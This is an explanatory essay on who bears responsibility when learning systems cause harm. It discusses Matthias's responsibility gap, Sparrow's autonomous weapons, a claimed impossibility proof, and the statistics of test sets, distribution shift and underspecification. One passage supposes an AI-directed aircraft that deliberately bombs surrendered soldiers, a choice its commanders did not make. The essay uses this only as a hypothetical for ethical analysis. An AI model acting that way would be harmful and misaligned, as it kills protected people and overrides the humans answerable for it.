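# Who Is Responsible for What a Learning System Does? Limited Generalisation, Unwritten Tasks and the Producer

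## What does it mean to hold a producer responsible for what a machine does?

In moral philosophy and law, responsibility for a machine concerns who must answer for the harm when it injures someone or makes a bad decision. The candidates are usually the producer, meaning the person or company that designs, builds and releases the machine, and the operator, meaning whoever puts it to use. People have settled habits for choosing between them in the case of candles and cars, but learning systems unsettle those habits. A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from a process that adjusts numbers inside it using examples or rewards, rather than from rules that someone wrote. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that the producer of such a system cannot justly be held responsible for behaviour that it could neither predict nor control. The title refers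 to the harms for which nobody is then responsible.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that screens lung images for cancer. The program scores each scan, and the hospital calls in patients with high scores for further tests. It gives a low score to a scan with a tumour in it, no doctor checks the scan, and the patient is diagnosed a year late. This case is invented, but people have built similar software. Matthias discusses a system that learned to pick out cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann mention software that detects lung cancer in radiographs, which they think is especially useful in poorer regions with too few radiologists.

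### What "responsible" can mean

If the patient says that the company is responsible for her late diagnosis, she might mean any of several things, and some can be true while others are false.

She might mean only that the company helped to cause it. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate causal responsibility with a laboratory accident. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible for their deaths. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would cause the same deaths but would also be blameworthy, meaning that it would be fitting to blame her. Matthias, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, lists resentment and censure among the reactions that count as blame, with gratitude and praise as their counterparts for good deeds. Lauwaert and Oimann hold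 that blame always requires some causal involvement, in a broad sense that includes giving the order. The late diagnosis has many causes in that sense, including the company's program, the hospital's decision to do without a second reader and perhaps the technician who positioned the patient, so showing that the company was one of them settles very little about who is to blame.

Blaming the program itself achieves little. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that anger and punishment make sense only towards something they can affect, and do not think present machines can be affected in this way.

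*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) describes a stage between causing a harm and being to blame for it, which Duff calls answerability. In Duff's example, you come home to find your parked car smashed, and a man tells you that he drove into it. You would not blame him at once, but you would expect him to explain, and if he shrugged and walked off you could fairly criticise him for that alone. His explanation may clear him, for example if swerving was the only way to miss a small boy who ran into the road, or if the steering failed although he had looked after the car. Swerving to avoid a snail would not clear him. Duff argues that answerability is strict in ordinary moral life, so people must account even for harm they did by pure accident. On that view the company owes the patient an explanation whether or not it did anything wrong.

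"Responsible" can also name a duty that comes with a position and exists before anything has gone wrong. The scientist has to check her tubes for cracks and make sure the room is properly sealed. Such duties can require success as well as effort. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, observes that parents must see that their children get fed and that a captain must bring the ship in safely. He says the same kind of duty falls on the people who run and staff a manufacturing company. Lauwaert and Oimann do not think the responsibility gap rules out such duties. They think developers who cannot foresee a system's decisions have to consider its possible ill effects more carefully than other designers do.

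Finally, the patient may want compensation. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Punishment without fault is harder to defend. Duff's example is the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without any way of knowing it. Duff thinks such convictions unjust because a conviction condemns. An order to make good the damage need not condemn anybody, so his objection has much less force against it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, liability included, and concludes that the producer of a learning system can be neither blamed nor made liable. But an argument for one of these conclusions may not establish the other.

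### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The control condition requires that the person could affect the outcome, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew of it or could have known. Duff shows how each can fail with an example in which you knock over a Ming vase in a friend's hall. If a running child shoved you into it, you had no control over what happened. If you opened a door and your friend had just put the vase behind it, you controlled your movements but could not have known they would break it. In both cases you broke the vase, but your friend has no grounds to blame you.

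Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the staff booklet unread, or ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, his ignorance would be his own fault, and most philosophers would say it does not fully excuse him. This is why writers often state the condition in terms of what a person could reasonably have foreseen.

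Philosophers disagree about how much she must have been able to foresee. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, require the belief that an event of exactly this kind might follow, so John would need to have thought of a broken arm. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, require only that she could have foreseen something more general, that someone might get hurt. A company that knows its program will miss some tumours, without knowing whose, easily meets the looser requirement. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on how finely we sort events into kinds. The company certainly expected missed tumours, but nobody may have thought of a missed tumour of this shape, half hidden by a rib, in a patient with old scarring.

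Matthias groups both conditions under the heading of control. A person is responsible only if he "knows the particular facts surrounding his action" and can choose freely among suitable alternatives in light of them. The word "particular" matters because a producer knows many general facts about its product but rarely knows the particular facts about each use.

### The traditional rule for machines

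Matthias states the rule that divides responsibility for ordinary machines between producer and operator. The operator is responsible for the consequences of using the machine as long as it works as its producer specified, and the producer is responsible if it departs from that specification. A specification states explicitly what the machine must do, so anyone can check the machine's behaviour against it.

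Matthias gives the example of a candle. Nobody reads a manual for a candle, but everyone in a given society knows how to use one and knows that it burns down, drips, and can set fire to a curtain that hangs too close. If a man uses a candle and his house burns down, we hold him fully responsible. But if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

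The rule follows from the two conditions. A manual describes how the device responds to the operator's actions. An operator who has the manual can predict the device and so use it as she decides, which Matthias describes as a transfer of control from the manufacturer to her. By switching the device on, she accepts responsibility along with control. When the candle exploded, its user lost control that she had every reason to think she had.

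Sometimes nobody is responsible under the rule. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by radio, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks we would not hold the technician or anyone else responsible. Society absorbs the loss, as it does with other faultless accidents, partly through taxes and insurance. Accidents for which nobody is responsible were therefore familiar before machines could learn.

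Matthias presents the rule as a description of what people usually do and supports it with examples, citing no court decisions or statutes. The rule reasonably makes the producer responsible, but it doesn't identify which people there are to blame. In the 1980s, software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability together led the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, to overdose six patients, three of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the case to illustrate what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The difficulty in that case is working out how much blame each of several people bears, whereas Matthias worries that there may be nobody to blame.

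### Writing a program and training one

Traditional software suits the rule well, because people write out the instructions that the computer follows. A lung-screening program, for example, might flag any bright spot wider than eight millimetres. Somebody chose that threshold, and anyone who can read the code can find it, ask why it is there and change it. Matthias says that errors in such programs are always the programmer's and that people can always find and fix them. This is an optimistic view of software, but it states the principle fairly.

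Tumours do not all look like bright spots of a certain width, and no one has managed to write down what they do look like, so the company trains its program instead. It starts with examples, say fifty thousand old scans, each labelled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer. It also needs a network of simple calculating units containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer of units. With incoming signals of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 1, 2 and −1, the total is 1.5. Changing the middle weight from 2 to 1 lowers the total to 0.6, which changes how the unit behaves without anyone writing a new rule.

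At first the weights are more or less random, and so are the scores. To improve them, the company picks an objective, which is a quantity for training to make as small (or as large) as possible. A simple one is the average distance between the program's score and the right answer. If a scan with cancer should score 1 and the program gives it 0.3, the distance is 0.7. The training procedure works out which way to change each weight to shrink the average, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The objective is only a stand-in for what the company wants, which is fewer late diagnoses without many needless biopsies.

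Low error on those fifty thousand scans would prove little, since the program may have fitted their peculiarities. The company has therefore kept back a test set of other labelled scans, which it did not use to adjust the weights. Suppose the program catches 94 of every 100 cancers in the test set. The company is satisfied, fixes the weights permanently and starts selling the program.

The finished program contains no list of what it has learned. Matthias stresses that people instead find out what a network of this kind will do by giving it test cases and watching, much as an examiner finds out what a student knows. He also grants that the method's attraction is that a trainer can get a network to make distinctions she could not spell out herself.

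With the hand-written program, the traditional rule would be easy to apply to the late diagnosis. If the tumour was six millimetres wide, the program worked as specified, and the hospital had accepted the eight-millimetre cut-off when it bought the program. One might still blame the company for choosing eight millimetres, but the rule doesn't address that complaint because it takes the specification as given. If the tumour was twelve millimetres wide and the program missed it, there was a fault, and the company is responsible.

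The trained program has no cut-off against which to check a missed cancer, and every multiplication ran correctly. The company promised that the program would find 94 cancers in 100, and this patient may be one of the other six, so the company will deny that the program departed from any standard. If we instead take the promise to be that the program finds every cancer, then every miss is a fault, and we are holding the company to a standard that no radiologist meets. The hospital can also object that it could not tell from the 94-in-100 figure which scans the program would get wrong, so it never had the kind of control over the machine that, under the traditional rule, justifies holding the operator responsible.

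## Why would a machine that learns weaken its producer's responsibility?

In the dispute over the late diagnosis, the company can say that its program had no fault, and the hospital can say that it had no way of telling which scans the program would get wrong. Matthias thinks that both may be right, and that nobody is then left to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the particular facts and could choose between alternatives in light of them.
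2. The producer of a learning system cannot predict what the system will do in a particular situation, and so does not have enough control over it.
3. The operator does not have enough control either, because no manual can tell her how the system will respond and she often cannot supervise it.
4. Nobody else had enough control.
5. Therefore, for some of the harm that learning systems do, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

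On the third premise, Matthias points out that a car's navigation computer has information the driver lacks, and that the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building handles too many variables too quickly for a person to check it in real time. In other cases supervision would cost too much. He also claims that we cannot do without such machines, because tasks like traffic control and planetary exploration are too complicated for programs that people can verify. If we could do without them, a society that disliked the responsibility gap could refuse to build them.

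Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, reconstruct the argument in four steps. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do. So none of them has full control over the chain of causes that leads to the damage. People are responsible only for what they control, so none of them is responsible. Nobody else is responsible either, so there is a gap. These steps match the list above. Both versions leave out the claim that we need these machines, because it affects what to do about the gap, not whether the gap exists.

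Their word "full" points to a weakness in the argument, though. A driver does not have full control over a car on an icy road, and we still blame her for driving too fast. Matthias himself requires only "enough" control, so he has to show that unpredictability leaves the producer with less than that. It does not always do so, since an owner who cannot predict when her dog will bite can still control it by keeping it on a lead.

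Marino and Tamburrini object that the control requirement applies only to moral responsibility. The law has long held parents, pet owners and factory owners liable for damage they did not control. If they are right, Matthias's argument shows at most that there may be nobody to blame, and he is wrong to extend it to liability.

### Four producers and their pleas

Matthias illustrates the argument with four cases, and the producers' excuses differ more than he lets on.

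He then supposes that the Mars vehicle learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the ground with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and it uses these records to avoid ground that looks difficult. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, that ground which looks similar is usually similar to drive on, and that the decision relied on records the vehicle collected on Mars after he wrote the program. This is a fairly good defence. But if a hole full of dust looks just like flat sand, his assumption that similar-looking ground is similar to drive on failed, and he could have questioned that assumption on Earth.

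The second machine is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this wait, even with a mathematical proof that the system would eventually reach the shortest average waiting time. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate issue.

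In the cancer case, the designers built the biopsy system to make missed cancers very unlikely, at the expense of more false alarms. A false alarm can cost a healthy patient money and cause her great distress. Matthias defends the programmer by arguing that no machine is unfailing, that the programmer rightly pushed the errors towards the less dangerous kind, and that everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand. Nor could the programmer have insisted that a pathologist check each result, because the system is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. This defence relies little on the system's unpredictability. The programmer foresaw false alarms and chose them over missed cancers, much as Duff's driver chose to swerve to avoid the boy. Defending him on the grounds that he chose well assumes that he had some control.

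The last case is a robot dog, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO, that can alter its walking style to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody, because the development was unforeseeable. I find it hard to call that unforeseeable. Even if nobody predicted a gallop, a company that lets a toy change how it moves in homes with children, and rewards it for saving power, can be expected to ask whether it might start moving faster.

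### From coder to creator

To support the second premise, Matthias recounts a history of programming in which the programmer gives up more control with each new method. He begins with the "coder", who writes every statement of a program in a language such as C and can explain how each part works.

Expert systems take away some of this. The programmer writes facts and rules, such as rules for diagnosing a faulty motor, and separate software searches through them for conclusions in an order she may not know. Matthias does not think this matters much, because she can still read the rules and correct a wrong one.

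A neural network has no rules to read. The programmer sets the number of layers and decides what the inputs and outputs mean, but she can only find out what the network has learned by testing it. Matthias thinks it is even more important that she cannot look inside the network to see what it has failed to learn.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results, removes the boundary between training and use. Matthias thinks even testing gives an incomplete picture of the system, because its weights keep changing afterwards.

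Genetic programming goes further. It grew out of genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. To find a route through a maze, for example, a programmer can write routes as strings of "left" and "right", generate many at random, delete those that run into walls, and combine the survivors into new routes until some reach the exit. In a genetic algorithm, she still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, the programs themselves evolve, so machine-made code comes between the programmer and her product.

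Finally, an autonomous agent, meaning a program or robot that acts without supervision, may run entirely out of its producer's sight. She may not learn that something has gone wrong until it is too late to step in. By this stage Matthias calls her a creator of "software organisms". She has passed part of her control to the machine and part to the environment in which it runs.

The history is useful, but it does not separate several kinds of loss. Genetic programming produces programs that a person could read, so in that respect its products are less obscure than a neural network, although Matthias places them further along. Losing sight of a machine has nothing to do with learning, since a Mars vehicle that never learns is just as far away. The talk of passing on control also hides a difference from the traditional rule, under which the producer uses a manual to pass control to an operator,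 who can answer for what she does with it. If the producer's control really went to the environment, nobody took over the responsibility that came with it, because the environment cannot answer for anything.

### Why trial and error needs errors

Matthias makes the stronger claim that errors are a precondition of reinforcement learning and "not merely a product flaw". An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a lift controller can park idle lifts in the lobby or on the 34th floor. Parking in the lobby gives an average wait of 40 seconds. Parking on the 34th floor gives 60 seconds on an ordinary day but only 25 during a conference on that floor. The controller has no record of conferences and can compare the two only by trying both. Each trial of the 34th floor on an ordinary day adds 20 seconds to the average wait. If the producer forbids such trials, the controller will keep parking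 lifts in the lobby throughout the conference.

A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes do worse than it could have done, even if nobody made a mistake in building it. Its creator must explicitly permit errors, or it will stop improving. Matthias contrasts this with the usual view that technology works without errors when people do it properly.

I think Matthias is right about this, but it excuses less than he suggests. The producer decides which actions the system may try. A rule that no passenger may wait longer than five minutes would have got the executive to his meeting, and the controller could still have learned where to park. The producer could also let the system make most of its mistakes in a simulated building before anyone uses it. Matthias would answer that traffic in a real building keeps changing, so a useful system has to go on learning there. That may be true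 of lifts, but it doesn't apply to the biopsy system, which learns from labelled images and isn't trying anything out when it gets a cell wrong.

### Systems that go on learning and systems that stop

Matthias defines machine learning by a machine's ability to change its own rules while operating. The lung-screening program from the previous section doesn't meet that definition, because the company fixed its weights before selling it, and he gives no sign that the biopsy system keeps changing either. Yet he also says that neural networks are unpredictable because nobody can read their weights, which is true whether or not the weights change. This ambiguity affects his whole argument, because he treats changing rules and unreadable weights as the same loss of control, although they give the producer different excuses.

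With a continuing learner like the lift, the version that left the executive waiting may never have existed in the manufacturer's laboratory. To predict the wait, the manufacturer would have needed to know all the traffic in the building since installation. With a fixed learner like the screening program, the company tested exactly what it sold. Given the patient's scan, it could have computed the same low score at any time. But it did not have the scan, and it did not understand why the weights give that scan a low score.

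In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, a study of how victims could prove their claims, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) also distinguish "frozen" systems from those that keep learning. They stress that frozen systems are unpredictable too. Even tiny changes in an input can change the output abruptly, and in some models the output also depends on an internal state left over from earlier inputs, so the same input can give different results. When systems keep learning, two copies of one product can also come to behave differently in different surroundings, and learning something new can suddenly erase what a system had learned before.

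For this reason they think it highly unlikely that safety rules will allow learning after release where it could make a product dangerous. Regulators certify a particular version of a system, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from that version. They cite a preliminary consensus in 2021, among those working on vehicle safety rules, that such learning should not be allowed. Under the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, a high-risk system could continue to learn, but a change that might affect its compliance would require a new assessment. They read this as permitting such learning only when the provider can predict how performance will change, which may be practically impossible. They conclude that it is more realistic to worry about the unpredictability of systems that do not learn after release.

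This was a forecast, and it mainly concerned products that can injure people. Systems that adapt to individual users do keep learning, and they are reportedly common. But the general picture fits today's best-known systems fairly well. A chatbot's weights are normally fixed at release, and its producer changes them by releasing another version, though its behaviour in a conversation still varies with the text it has received. So for most systems that people now worry about, the producer has little or no basis for the lift manufacturer's excuse that the product changed after it was sold, and has to argue instead that it did not understand the system it released.

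*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents without drawing this distinction. It argues that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what it does and developers cannot predict it. As with Marino and Tamburrini's "full" control, a lack of complete control would show that nobody is responsible only if responsibility required complete control.

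### Sparrow's weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues for a similar gap in responsibility, but his argument relies less on prediction. He imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the machine made no targeting error, knew the full situation and had a reason for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. We would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime.

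Sparrow gives two reasons why programmers who were not negligent may escape blame. They may have told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who sent it into battle anyway took on the responsibility. More importantly, an autonomous system can by definition make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, especially if it learns from experience. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do "once they have left their care".

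Sparrow then considers the commanding officer. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and he thinks this model works for weapons that are merely unreliable. It fails if the weapon really chooses its targets, because the officer would then answer for decisions that were not hers. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which no machine that existed or was planned at the time came close to having. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

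He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that respect for the enemy demands at least that. He therefore concludes that we should not use the machines, whereas Matthias assumes they will be used and asks society to adapt its rules.

Sparrow's comparison with parents depends on what he means by autonomy. We stop blaming parents for what their grown children do largely because the children can answer for themselves, and Sparrow denies that the weapon can. Parents often answer for young children, and Marino and Tamburrini use parents to make the opposite point about learning robots. Producers also keep powers that the parents of adults lack, since they can test a system again, change it or recall it. Sparrow remains agnostic about whether any weapon is autonomous in the relevant sense, and he says that existing ones are still like other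 long-range weapons that may go astray.

### A claimed proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that for some groups of people and AI agents no legitimate way of allocating responsibility exists. They imagine dividing the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and lay down four conditions:

- Attributability: only someone whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
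- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability of that outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must exceed some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies where people and AI agents form a feedback loop, as when a program advises a trader and then adjusts to what the trader does. It also requires three technical assumptions. Each AI agent's actions must be a mixture of what a human would approve and a policy of its own. An agent must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some effect on that outcome. The effects that pass around the loop must die down, so that the group settles into one stable state.

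Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of the information in its beliefs the supervisor does not share. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop and n the number of members. The paper argues that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, no member's share of responsibility can then exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares total at most n(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, that total is less than 1 and completeness fails. In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth unassigned.

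The arithmetic is correct and uses all four conditions except non-vacuity. The paper's reasoning limits how much a member's information reveals about the outcome, but the bound on foresight does not seem to follow from that. If an outcome happens 95 times in 100, a person can expect it with a probability of 0.95 while knowing nothing about the particular case. One inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the final bound leaves it out.

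The foreseeability condition is also much stronger than it looks. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger once. If the stranger dies, the condition caps the man's share of responsibility at one sixth, the probability of death. Nobody else did anything, so five sixths of the responsibility belongs to no one, even though no AI system is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that groups without a loop are always governable, but the allocation they rely on works only if everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1, which they assume. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups checked that the formulas agree with each other, and they acknowledge that this is not evidence about real systems.

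The theorem has little bearing on producers in any case. Someone outside the loop gets no share because the model assumes that outsiders' actions don't change how the members work. But a producer's main action is to determine how one of the members works, and the model treats that as already fixed. The producer's zero share therefore follows from the model's assumptions. The lung-screening program is not in a loop, because it scores a scan and does not adjust to the doctor's reply.

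### Which premises are about facts

Matthias makes three factual claims: producers cannot predict particular decisions, operators often cannot supervise these systems, and no one else controls them. Engineers could show any of these to be false for a given product, and the answer may differ between a system that has stopped learning and one that is still learning. His claim that we cannot do without such machines is partly factual, but he also appeals to what most citizens would find acceptable, which may change.

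The first premise is a moral claim about what a person must know and be able to do before it is fair to blame her, so testing cannot confirm or refute it. The second premise also contains a moral judgement, because it moves from "cannot predict" to "does not have enough control", and engineers cannot measure how much control is enough. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) accepts that Sparrow's commander cannot foresee what the weapon will do, but concludes that she still meets the control condition because she could have chosen not to switch it on. Matthias could accept all the same facts and reply that she controlled the launch but not the killing. They disagree about whether control over the launch is enough, and the same disagreement arises over a producer's decision to release a system.

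## What can a producer know about a system trained on a finite set of examples?

To judge a producer for releasing a system, we have to ask what the producer could have known at the time. Hospitals ran the lung-screening program on patients unknown to its producer, which had inferred everything it believed about them from the scans it had.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a scan has just ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it shows a bright spot and whether the spot has a ragged edge. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scans. A rule labels each of them "cancer" or "healthy", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. If the company's examples cover 500 of the possible scans, 2⁵²⁴ of the rules label all 500 correctly. For any other scan, exactly half of those rules give the label "cancer" and half give "healthy".

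The examples alone therefore give no reason to expect either answer on a new scan. Training goes beyond the examples because the procedure favours some rules over others, such as those that treat similar scans alike. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The programmer of Matthias's Mars vehicle relied on one when he assumed that similar-looking ground is similar to drive on.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D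 = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day and the same early curve. But the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is about 30% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In the paper's own simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of the fitting procedure.

The general difficulty is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. However many cases we have observed, it does not follow logically that the next one will be like them. Marino and Tamburrini argue that machine learning has the same problem. Developers treat a good result on a test set as evidence that the system will do well on all other cases, which assumes that the examples are representative. They think this assumption is as hard to justify as the inductive conclusions of scientists and other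 people.

If they are right, the problem of induction alone does not excuse the company. A radiologist who learned from a few thousand scans faces the same problem, as does a programmer who has tested a hand-written program on finitely many inputs, and nobody concludes that they know nothing about the next case. A more useful question is how strong a conclusion a given set of examples supports, and under what conditions.

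### What learning theory guarantees

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory gives a precise answer for an idealised learner. The learner receives examples drawn at random from a fixed source and picks a rule. The rule is "approximately correct" if it is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of cases from that source. The learner is "probably" approximately correct if it finds such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some method can do this for any ε and δ, however small, with a reasonable amount of computation.

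The calculation is short if there are N candidate rules and one of them is right. Take a bad candidate, meaning one that errs on more than ε of the cases. The chance that it gets m random examples all right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad candidate survives all m examples is then at most N·e^(−εm). To push this below δ, the learner needs

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

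With a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. But a small neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^(32,000,000) different forms. For that network the same formula gives about 2.2 billion examples, and the company has fifty thousand. Theorists have sharper formulas, but producers rely mostly on a test set.

Marino and Tamburrini list further reasons why a robot's maker may be unable to offer a PAC guarantee. Some simply stated classes of rules are provably not PAC-learnable. The basic theory also assumes that the candidate rules include some arbitrarily close to the right one and that every training label is correct. They ask how anyone could check the first assumption for a machine that learns to recognise tigers from pictures, when nobody can write down the right rule for tigers. Some versions of the theory drop both assumptions,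 which weakens these objections. But all the standard versions still assume that the examples and the later cases come from the same source.

Their other point holds for every version. A PAC guarantee limits how often the system errs, but it doesn't rule out that the rare errors will be "particularly disastrous". Every error counts equally towards ε, whether the program sends a healthy patient for an unnecessary second scan or misses a tumour that a first-year student would have spotted. Suppose the lung program has a failure that affects one scan in 100,000 and always kills the patient. A test on 10,000 scans would miss this failure about nine times in ten, and the program would then kill about ten patients in every million scanned.

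### What the company's test shows

Suppose the test set holds 10,000 scans, 500 of them with cancer. The program finds 470 of the cancers, which matches the company's claim that it finds 94 in 100. It misses the other 30 and raises 70 false alarms, making 100 errors, or 1% of all scans.

The true error rate, over all the patients from whom the test scans were randomly sampled, could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much higher. With n independent cases, the chance that the observed rate falls short of the true one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% with n = 10,000 gives t = 0.012, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is less than 1.2 percentage points above the observed rate, or below about 2.2%. This means that if many companies used the same method, at least 95 in 100 would state a limit that held. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for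 low error rates because it works for any rate, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a lower limit.

| Test scans | Errors | Observed rate | 95% limit (Hoeffding) | 95% limit (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 500 with cancer | 30 | 6% | 11.5% | 8% |
| 150 with old scarring | 0 | 0% | 10% | 2% |

The company knows much less about missed cancers than about errors in general, because it had only 500 cancers to count. It knows even less about small groups. Suppose that 150 of the test patients had old scarring on their lungs and the program got all of them right. If the true error rate for such patients were p, the chance of no errors would be (1 − p)^150, which is 5% when p is about 2%. So a perfect score is compatible with an error rate twice the overall one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n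 cases without an error is about 3/n. To rule out the freak failure by testing, the company would need about 300,000 scans without an instance of it.

These limits also assume that the company used its test set once. If it trained 200 versions of the program and sold whichever scored best, that version's score partly reflects luck, and allowing for 200 attempts raises the Hoeffding limit from 2.2% to 3.0%. Marino and Tamburrini warn that systems can overfit test data as well as training data, which means fitting accidental features of the data at the expense of accuracy on other cases. They quote an experiment in which overfitting cut the accuracy of one older learning method by 10–25% on most of its tasks.

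If a million patients go through the program and the true error rate is exactly 1%, the company can expect about 10,000 wrong results, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 300. With the same mix of patients as in the test, about 3,000 of the errors would be missed cancers. The company cannot tell for certain in advance which results will be wrong, though it can do a little better than chance because a score close to the cut-off is more likely to be wrong. A hospital could send those scans to a doctor, which would leave the errors the program made with a confident score.

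### When the scans come from somewhere else

Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that the test scans and the hospital's scans are independent draws from the same source, like successive rolls of one die. Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that real data seldom meet this condition fully, and that a system often performs poorly when the cases in use differ even slightly from those in training. A difference between the cases in training or testing and those in use is called distribution shift. For example, vision systems can fail to recognise familiar objects in new lighting, from a new angle or against a new background.

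Sometimes only the mix of cases differs between the test and actual use. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 test scans came from an older make of scanner, and the program got 20 of them wrong, along with 80 of the other 9,900. The overall error rate is still 1%. A hospital that uses only the older scanner will see errors on roughly 20% of its scans, although the program is unchanged and the company reported its test honestly. If the company had recorded which scanner made each scan, it could have predicted this.

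If a scanner contributed nothing to the test set, any error rate on its images from 0 to 100% is compatible with the test results. Hoeffding's inequality, the rule of three and the PAC guarantee give no bound in this case, because they all assume that the cases come from the same source. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a system would need to learn causes as well as correlations to perform well beyond its original conditions, and that this takes data from several sources and deliberate interventions.

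A test set can share a flaw with the training set. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the collected images, so using them would raise the program's score on a test set drawn from the same collection. But the marks would be missing when a doctor consulted the program before judging the lesion herself.

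### Fifty copies of one program

In the case of the ink, one would expect any two programs trained on those images to go wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed in 2020 that identically trained programs can also go wrong in different ways. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on the ordinary test. They trained the same program several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then checked that the copies scored alike on the ordinary test and tried them under new conditions.

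Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between them. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation caused the most variation between copies of the corruptions reported, while changed brightness gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. For every corruption, a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

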